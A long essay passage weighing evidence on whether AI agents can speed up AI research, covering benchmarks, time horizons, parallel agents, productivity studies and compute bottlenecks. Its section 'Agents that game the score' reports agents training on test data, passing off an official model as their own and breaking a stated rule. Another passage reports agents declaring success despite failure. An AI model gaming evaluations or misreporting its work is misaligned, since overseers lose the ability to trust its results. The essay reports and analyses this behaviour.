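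Lambert also doubts that getting better at some tasks will make models better at building models. Researchers are now trying to train that skill directly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training tasks for agents and records their attempts, so that a model can learn post-training from the records. If this works, models could get better at post-training through practice, as they did at programming. But most of the practice tasks would still have a known target, so they might not teach a model to choose the target.

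Better models do speed up this kind of work when a person is involved. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used a randomly assigned AI model and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear score, the kind of task where both sides would expect AI to help most.

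### Agents that game the score

An agent that has to raise a score may find a way to do it without improving the model. PostTrainBench uses another language model to look for cheating and gives flagged runs only the base model's score. That model flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs.

Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 trained on the complete GPQA test, repeated ten times, and said in a code comment that this was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own work after several failed attempts at training. Opus 4.6 was once subtler, copying test problems into its training data and changing the function names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data, but used them about four and a half hours later, after its own attempts had failed. The instruction had probably dropped out of its working memory by then.

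Rank and colleagues' results don't really support their suggestion that more capable agents cheat more. They suggest this because the top scorer also cheated the most, but the judge never flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, less than two points behind.

Cheating that the laboratory catches is a modest loss. If a seventh of all runs cheat, it wastes a seventh of the compute. Cheating that it misses is much worse, because an automated loop keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose that agents cheat in only 2% of runs and that a laboratory picks the best of 50. The chance that at least one of the 50 is a cheat is

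$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$$

and a run that trained on the answers will probably beat the honest ones. The more experiments agents run, the more a laboratory has to spend on checking the winners. This is a good example of a loss that grows with automation, unlike a fixed delay. Better monitoring would reduce it, and Intology did have the benchmark's creators check its results for cheating.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that are hard to score

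PostTrainBench covers one part of model development. METR's time horizons cover a wider range of software and research tasks, all of which have checkable answers. METR times skilled people on each task, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time.

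*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

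A model with a 27-hour horizon may not be able to do a day's work reliably. If $k$ is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours, and 95% of the time on tasks that take about an hour and a half.

The exact horizons are uncertain, partly because paying experts to spend days on a test is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) uses 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

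Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the older progress less impressive and the recent progress more impressive, because every doubling since March 2025 has been in the harder range.

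None of this shows how well the skills transfer to work without a clear answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

METR's November report included some tasks of this sort. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

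This is probably the most relevant result for Lambert's argument, because designing an evaluation means deciding what a model should get better at. The failure supports him for now. The improvement within a year is a reason to doubt that the failure is permanent, but two verbal grades are weak evidence of a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

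Messy work is also harder for agents than a benchmark would suggest. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The last figure counts against both Lambert's account, which implies that agents should be good at inference code because it is easy to test, and the case for a fast takeoff, which requires them to be good at it.

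### Choosing what to try

OpenAI's September announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), adds that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. That could mean the agents are bad at these tasks, or just that nobody has tried using them this way.

When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of people, the 2025 models scored 50% and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, scored 64%. This is some of the best evidence that research taste, or something close to it, improves along with other abilities. It doesn't show that a model could run a research programme, which involves hundreds of interdependent decisions. A model could be better at most of the individual decisions and still work on the wrong question for six months.

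In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026), Trehan and Chopra had a team of six agents try four times to take a machine-learning idea all the way to a finished paper. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI as first author.

The agents tended to fall back on whatever was common in their training data. When the planned method was difficult, they drifted towards a simpler one. They lost track of earlier decisions and declared success despite obvious failure. They also showed poor judgement in designing experiments. Four attempts with 2025 models are weak evidence about the agents of December 2026, which are far better at long tasks. Better memory and more reliable coding would fix several of these faults, but not necessarily the poor judgement.

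PostTrainBench shows the same preference for familiar methods. The agents could use any training algorithm, but all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. This was partly sensible because ten hours on one GPU leaves little time to experiment, but many agents stopped well before the ten hours were up.

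### Can hill-climbing find a new paradigm?

Lambert's strongest version of this friction is his doubt that hill-climbing will lead to new kinds of model.

AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 are hard for him to explain. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractable in general (NP-hard) to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

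Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has driven much of AI's progress in mathematics. Training a model to raise a score can therefore produce an original idea that experts had failed to find, so Lambert can't assume that such training always yields only small refinements.

He can still argue that AI research differs from mathematics. A proof checker can determine whether even a very unusual proof is valid, with little computation. Researchers may need a large, expensive training run to find out whether a new way of training models is better, and even then the answer can depend on which abilities they measure.

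New ideas in AI also tend to perform worse than existing methods at first, because researchers have spent years tuning those methods. A promising alternative may be 3% worse on its first trial and 10% better after twenty adjustments, but Autoresearch would discard it after the first trial. A system could keep unusual ideas for longer, but it would have to spend resources on many that never worked. By contrast, an unfinished mathematical proof doesn't have to be better than an existing one at every step.

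The conjecture was also a precise question that people had already asked. That matters less than it might seem, because people have also asked for models that keep learning after release, though they have no agreed test for this. A laboratory could write one, perhaps by giving a model an unfamiliar job for a month and measuring how much it improves without forgetting its other skills. Agents could then work towards that score. But somebody has to design a test that the agents can't game, and a month is a long wait for each result.

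How much mathematical originality carries over to AI research therefore depends on how many good ideas about AI show an advantage on small models. If most do, as Karpathy's 20 changes did, agents can test thousands of ideas, and some may be as surprising as the new construction. If the important ones work only at large scale, agents may be just as inventive but have no quick way to find out which of their ideas are good.

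A fast takeoff may not require AI to invent a new paradigm. People could supply the occasional big idea while agents exploited it much faster than people can. Lambert's argument then holds only if existing methods stop yielding gains before they produce an AI that can also invent new paradigms. His October forecast that the easy efficiency gains will be gone within a few years gives this some support, but it covers how well software uses a chip and has much less bearing on how much models could gain from better training data and learning methods.

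## Whether thousands of agents can work on one research problem

Agents that do good research are far more useful to a laboratory if it can run thousands of them at once. Lambert doubts that it can. He thinks that some steps of research can't start until others finish, that copies of similar models produce similar ideas, and that people can direct and check only so many agents.

### The steps that have to wait

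If agents can share 90% of a project, Amdahl's law implies that going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes it only 9% faster. This assumes that the sequential tenth always takes the same time. If better models also do that part $s$ times as fast, and $N$ agents share a fraction $p$ of the work, the speedup is

$$S=\frac{1}{\frac{1-p}{s}+\frac{p}{N}}$$

| Speed of the sequential part | With 100 agents | With 10,000 agents |
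|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.2x | 10x |
| Twice as fast | 17x | 20x |
| Ten times as fast | 53x | 99x |

For a laboratory with 100 agents, doubling the speed of the sequential work is worth far more than adding 9,900 agents. So the law supports Lambert's claim that extra agents soon stop helping, but it gives no reason to think that better agents will. A model might read the results of one experiment and choose the next in minutes, where a person would have left it until the morning. (It can't make the experiment itself finish sooner just by thinking faster.)

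The law also applies to only one project at a time. If a laboratory divides 10,000 agents equally among 100 separate projects, each project gets 100 agents and can go 9.2 times as fast. Somebody then has to make the results work together in one model, and Lambert considers this the real skill of the best researchers.

### Many copies, few different ideas

Suppose the quality of research ideas follows a bell curve, and a laboratory tests every idea and keeps the best. If the ideas are independent, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. Let $m_n$ be this figure for $n$ ideas.

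Ideas from copies of the same model aren't independent. Part of their quality is common to all of them, and running more copies does nothing to improve that part. If the correlation between any two ideas is $\rho$, the expected quality of the best one is

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\times m_n$$

| Number of ideas | Best idea, if independent | Best idea, if the correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
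| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.72 |

Going from 100 agents to 10,000 therefore improves the best idea by about 1.3 standard deviations if the agents think independently, but by only 0.6 if their ideas correlate at 0.8. At that correlation, 10,000 agents do about as well as 15 equally good researchers who think independently.

The correlation of 0.8 is an illustration, but the true figure could well be high. The agents on PostTrainBench came from several companies and were free to use almost any training method, yet they all relied mainly on the same one. A laboratory can lower the correlation by coordinating its agents in ways that rival groups of human researchers can't. It can give agents different papers to start from, or keep a list of everything they have tried and tell each new agent to try something else.

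Much AI research also combines many improvements rather than picking the single best idea. Anthropic uses the term "compute multipliers" for methods that get the same model from less compute. Its co-founder Tom Brown said in a video for investors that these multipliers build on one another, according to a transcript by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Twenty separate gains of 3% would together make training about 1.8 times as efficient, and similar agents can still find them if they look in different places. Similarity is a bigger handicap when a laboratory needs one exceptional idea, such as a new kind of model, which Lambert thinks hill-climbing won't produce.

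### How many agents can one person direct?

Lambert doubts that many people could find 300 or 400 tasks a day for agents. Four hundred tasks in an eight-hour day would leave 72 seconds to think of each one and check the result.

How many agents a person can manage depends on how long each can work before it needs help. If an agent works for $r$ minutes and then needs $a$ minutes of attention, one person can keep

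$$\frac{r+a}{a}$$

agents busy. With half an hour of work and ten minutes of attention, that is four agents. If agents can work for ten hours and then need 20 minutes, it is 31. So longer time horizons could let an ordinary researcher direct the 30 or more agents that Lambert thinks only a few people can use well, without any change in the researcher.

But this works only if checking takes less time relative to the work. If ten hours of an agent's work takes 200 minutes to check, the answer is four again.

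Anthropic has published some of the best data on this. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, the agents that staff ran interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by doing "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents.

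The figures for researchers are more extreme. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports 19 agent hours for every human hour in the research organisation. It also reports that the share of meta-work grew from 10% to 22%, and that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. Despite the extra agents, the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

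If agents wait 80% of the time, instant replies would let the same sessions do up to five times as much work, though Anthropic is not necessarily losing four-fifths of its possible research. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses hardly any compute, so people can sensibly leave several open and return to whichever looks most useful.

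Agents that direct other agents could get around this limit, because an AI manager can work all night and a laboratory can run many copies of it. If Lambert is right that models too will soon run out of good tasks, the bottleneck will be ideas rather than human attention, and better models might have better ideas.

Some evidence suggests that large projects now need much less human direction. Brown said that moving Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. In 2026 Claude Mythos got it running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Anthropic was trying to sell shares when it released this example, and the task was easier to check than most research, since a correct port should make the model behave as it did on the old chips. Still, Lambert's account implies that people would have had to divide the job into pieces and supervise the work, and they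 did very little of either.

### Working faster or adding staff

Amdahl's law describes what happens when a team grows. Cotra argues that a tenfold labour uplift is instead like a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That researcher also does the sequential steps ten times as fast.

Adding workers speeds up a project much less than making each worker faster. If 90% of a project can be shared among workers, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, while one worker who does everything ten times as fast finishes it ten times as fast. In the Jones equation, with the exponent on researchers at 0.7, matching a tenfold speedup takes about 27 times as many people. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

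The comparison explains what a tenfold uplift would be worth, but it doesn't show that agents provide one. An agent that writes a program in two minutes makes its user faster, but thirty agents working on different things are closer to extra staff, and the person who reads their reports reads no faster than before.

Cotra gets her figure of ten by working backwards from the assumption that AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, so she reasons that laboratories must be finding better methods two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important, the uplift to labour must be the square of that, or four to nine, and must then keep rising as ideas get harder to find. Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower, but notes that ten is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have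 informally reported.

### What trials and surveys have found

Staff may be wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

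METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

These results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose that AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 90% on two others of the same length. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the measured saving is only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people leave.

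Parallel agents also made the timing unreliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Trials of this kind are therefore least useful for studying work with parallel agents, which is what Lambert's argument is about.

METR (2026) instead analysed transcripts of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated that Claude Code let them finish the tasks in those transcripts between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, and found that running several agents at once may have contributed to the larger speedups. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people use agents for the tasks that agents do best.

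Someone who uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of two days may also have added very little to the project. METR therefore asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased both their speed and the value of their work. They reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. On one version of the value question, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

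The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents came from its staff's networks. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

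Anthropic's surveys give much higher numbers. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The Decoder reports that the fourfold figure published in April came from a bigger survey, of 130 employees. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. An essay from Redwood Research suggests that employees who had thought about the question in some detail would have said about 1.5 times.

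The rise from 4 to about 12 by autumn is not a measured tripling, because the later figure comes from informal reports rather than a repeat of the same survey.

Lifland and colleagues argue that the trend is informative even if the levels are too high. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and a constant bias wouldn't produce such a rise. But the bias may well grow as models improve. As dashboards become easier to build, people build more of them, which widens the gap between how much faster they work and how much more value they produce.

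### What eight times as much code implies

A different method starts from the output of Anthropic's staff, who merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what this would imply for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest standard model, output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code makes a researcher

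$$8^{0.5}\approx 2.8$$

times as productive. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the most important code.

This also tests the strictest version of Lambert's bottleneck. Suppose that every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and of other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers would gain only the half of the week they used to spend on it, so they could do twice as much of everything else. They would then need twice as much code, and would have no use for eight times as much.

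So either extra code can partly replace other work, for example by letting a researcher run five experiments instead of working out which one to run, or much of the extra code has little value. Both are probably true. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. It would fall further if researchers produce code partly because it has become fun.

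### Why the gains shrink between code and product

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked gains from AI tools through the whole process of making software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

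This is how much more developers produced after adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own:

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

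Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work needed at each stage. Somebody has to decide whether a change is right, fit it in with other changes and judge when the product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what arrives from one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally and human effort stays the same, a stage that receives $X$ times as much work produces

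$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12\right)^{-1/3}$$

times as much output. Doubling $X$ raises output by 21%. That 21% raises the output of the following stage by only 9%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the first stage's output by no more than 26%. Real losses are smaller than in this example because agents also help with the later stages.

Some of the shrinkage arises because lines of code overstate useful work. Writing 17 times as many lines doesn't accomplish 17 times as much, especially if AI writes longer programs for the same job. The fall from commits to releases is better evidence of a bottleneck.

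There may be another bottleneck after release. Across four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Either the additional apps are poor or people take time to find them. The time people take to find new tools matters less to an AI laboratory, which is the first user of its own research tools. However, its researchers still have to interpret experimental results and combine the successful changes.

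The study has other limits. Developers chose when to adopt AI, the main data come from public projects, and software companies may turn code into products more efficiently than people who program in their spare time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools.

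Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they began using AI with how it changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times. The gain was only about 12% when developers started using AI, and it grew as they continued. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, and some other statistical methods give a much smaller average gain.

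The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. It coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is encouraging, but this measure wouldn't show whether code that works today will be hard to maintain in two years.

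### A limit that moves

The company's experience is evidence that human supervision doesn't set a fixed limit. When reviewers couldn't keep up, managers automated much of the reviewing, which shrank what Amdahl's law calls the sequential part of the work.

The effect on finished products has also grown as tools have improved. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, compared with 30% for all three kinds of tool. At Anthropic, code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

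Lambert's claim that using more AI at any one time brings diminishing returns is better supported. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Each doubling of spending went with only about 13% more pull requests. These figures somewhat exaggerate the diminishing returns, because developers were also moving to Claude Code from another tool whose cost isn't included, and the pull requests were getting larger.

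More agent time can be well worth buying even when returns diminish steeply. OpenAI's median researcher used almost no paid agent time in February 2026 and roughly $600 worth a day by late August, according to a company chart that Willison describes. If a researcher costs $3,000 a day, $600 of agent time a day pays for itself by making that person 20% more productive. The growth in spending shows that OpenAI expects at least a modest gain from more agents, but the labour uplift could still be far below 12.

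## How far experiments limit what faster researchers can do

Even if AI made Anthropic's researchers twelve times as fast, they would still have to find out which of their ideas work. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a network's design will help, so they have to use compute to train models with and without the change.

### Why small tests can mislead

Tests on small models would solve much of this problem if they were reliable, but they can mislead. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models were much larger.

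A more expensive mistake was in how researchers divided training compute between a bigger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured bigger networks. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the network and the text should grow at the same rate, now known as the Chinchilla rule. Later work traced the error partly to Kaplan's experiments using small models. The two rules give similar results at that size and diverge only in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Chinchilla rule made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute.

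### What happens when only the researchers speed up

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. A common one for this problem has a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour $L$ and experiment compute $E$ have equal weights, research effort is

$$F=\left(\tfrac12L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

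When $\sigma$ is 1, this becomes $\sqrt{L\times E}$. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and AI then makes labour ten times as productive while compute stays fixed. Research effort rises to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 times its old level. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the same uplift gives only

$$F=\frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{10}+\frac{0.5}{1}}\approx1.8$$

and even unlimited labour can't raise $F$ above 2, because the compute term in the denominator never shrinks.

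| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10x labour | Effort with 100x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | None |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | None |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 3.7x | 5x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |

The value of 0.7 that sceptics of a fast takeoff have applied to AI research is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, a weight of one-fifth raises the ceiling to 5, while two-thirds lowers it to 1.5. A laboratory with plenty of chips and few good researchers therefore has much more to gain from AI labour than one whose researchers are already waiting for chips.

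Self-improvement can also slow down without hitting a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of AI research spending. If $\sigma$ is 1 and AI can increase only the labour input, only the remaining third of the return to research counts. Their data imply a return of a little under 1 when both inputs grow, so with fixed compute it falls to about 0.3, far below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. This calculation treats better AI as more researchers of the same ability. If better algorithms also make each researcher smarter, the true return is higher.

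### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra's tenfold labour uplift depends on this kind of calculation, starting from METR's finding that the pace of progress roughly doubled.

If a laboratory's effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, with better methods contributing a factor of 3 and larger training runs a factor of 4, doubling the pace means fitting two normal years into one. Effective compute then has to grow 144-fold in a year. Larger training runs still contribute only a factor of 4, so better methods have to contribute a factor of 36. Since 36 is about $3^{3.3}$, the laboratory has to improve its methods 3.3 times as fast as before.

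Cotra's own estimate for this step is 2.5 to 3, which would be right if better methods normally supply half to two-thirds of progress. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup, and how much of it AI caused, are uncertain. She squares these figures to get the labour uplift, which assumes that $\sigma$ is 1 and the weights are equal.

Changing $\sigma$ makes a large difference to the answer:

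| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift needed for 2x effort | For 2.5x | For 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3x | 4.7x | 6.1x |
| 1 | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.7 | 5.4x | 12x | 26x |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Given the bottom row, METR's finding is useful evidence about $\sigma$. If Anthropic is improving its methods 2.5 times as fast, and entirely because of faster labour, then $\sigma$ can't be as low as 0.5 with equal weights. But Anthropic may also have run many more experiments, in which case the finding is much weaker evidence about substitution.

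The required uplift then grows as the easy ideas run out. Suppose a laboratory has to triple its research effort each time its methods become three times as efficient, to keep improving them at the same rate. At twice the old rate, efficiency rises ninefold in a year, so effort has to rise ninefold too. Ordinary growth in staff and chips supplies a factor of 3, and AI has to supply the remaining factor of 3. Because effort grows only with the square root of the labour uplift, the uplift has to grow ninefold. If it starts at 4, it must reach 12 after six months and 36 after a year.

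The figure of 12 matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff. But a full year at the new pace would require 36, which hardly anyone claims, so the match isn't strong evidence for Cotra's estimate.

The calculation also assumes that experiment compute grew at its usual rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a laboratory with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. A tenfold increase in labour alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, but a tenfold increase in both makes it ten times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute is included, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

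If a laboratory buys more compute because AI has made it worthwhile, whether AI should get the credit for that compute is partly a matter of definition. The definition matters a great deal for a takeoff within months, because a laboratory can't keep multiplying its chips that quickly.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

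Their method uses the fact that compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Suppose its price halves while wages stay the same. If $\sigma$ is 2, a company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will use four times as much compute per researcher, and so spend twice as much on it. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it will use only about 1.4 times as much and spend less than before. The equation is

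$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}}\right)=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}\right)$$

so $\sigma$ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu get 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute.

In a second version of the estimate, researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. The input is therefore the number of these experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Computation has become cheaper, but frontier runs have grown so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages. Companies have still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as they would if researchers were of little use without such experiments. The resulting estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10. Although $\sigma$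 cannot be negative in the model, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

So the same companies' spending implies either that compute is no great obstacle or that it is an absolute one, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu mention one point in favour of the second conclusion. If only raw compute mattered, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but it does, enormously.

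The data are too poor to settle the matter. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure the effect of changing it. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second version's estimate badly wrong. That version fits the data almost perfectly, but partly because the same figures for training compute appear on both sides of its equation.

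The first version's estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and the way compute is priced. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that compute eventually puts a ceiling on progress.

Better records from the same years still couldn't show what happens when researchers think ten times as fast or become much better at choosing experiments. Companies added labour in this period by hiring people, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research.

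### Methods that pay off only in large models

Fixed compute causes a second problem if the best methods are only worth using in ever larger training runs. An earlier study found that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To test how much past progress depended on larger training runs, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model, individually and in combination, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

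Most improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined gain was only a factor of 7.9. Anthropic's compute multipliers may compound, but these improvements did so only partly.

The big exception was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its predecessor, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a gain of 352 times. Together with the factor of 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule, this accounts for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

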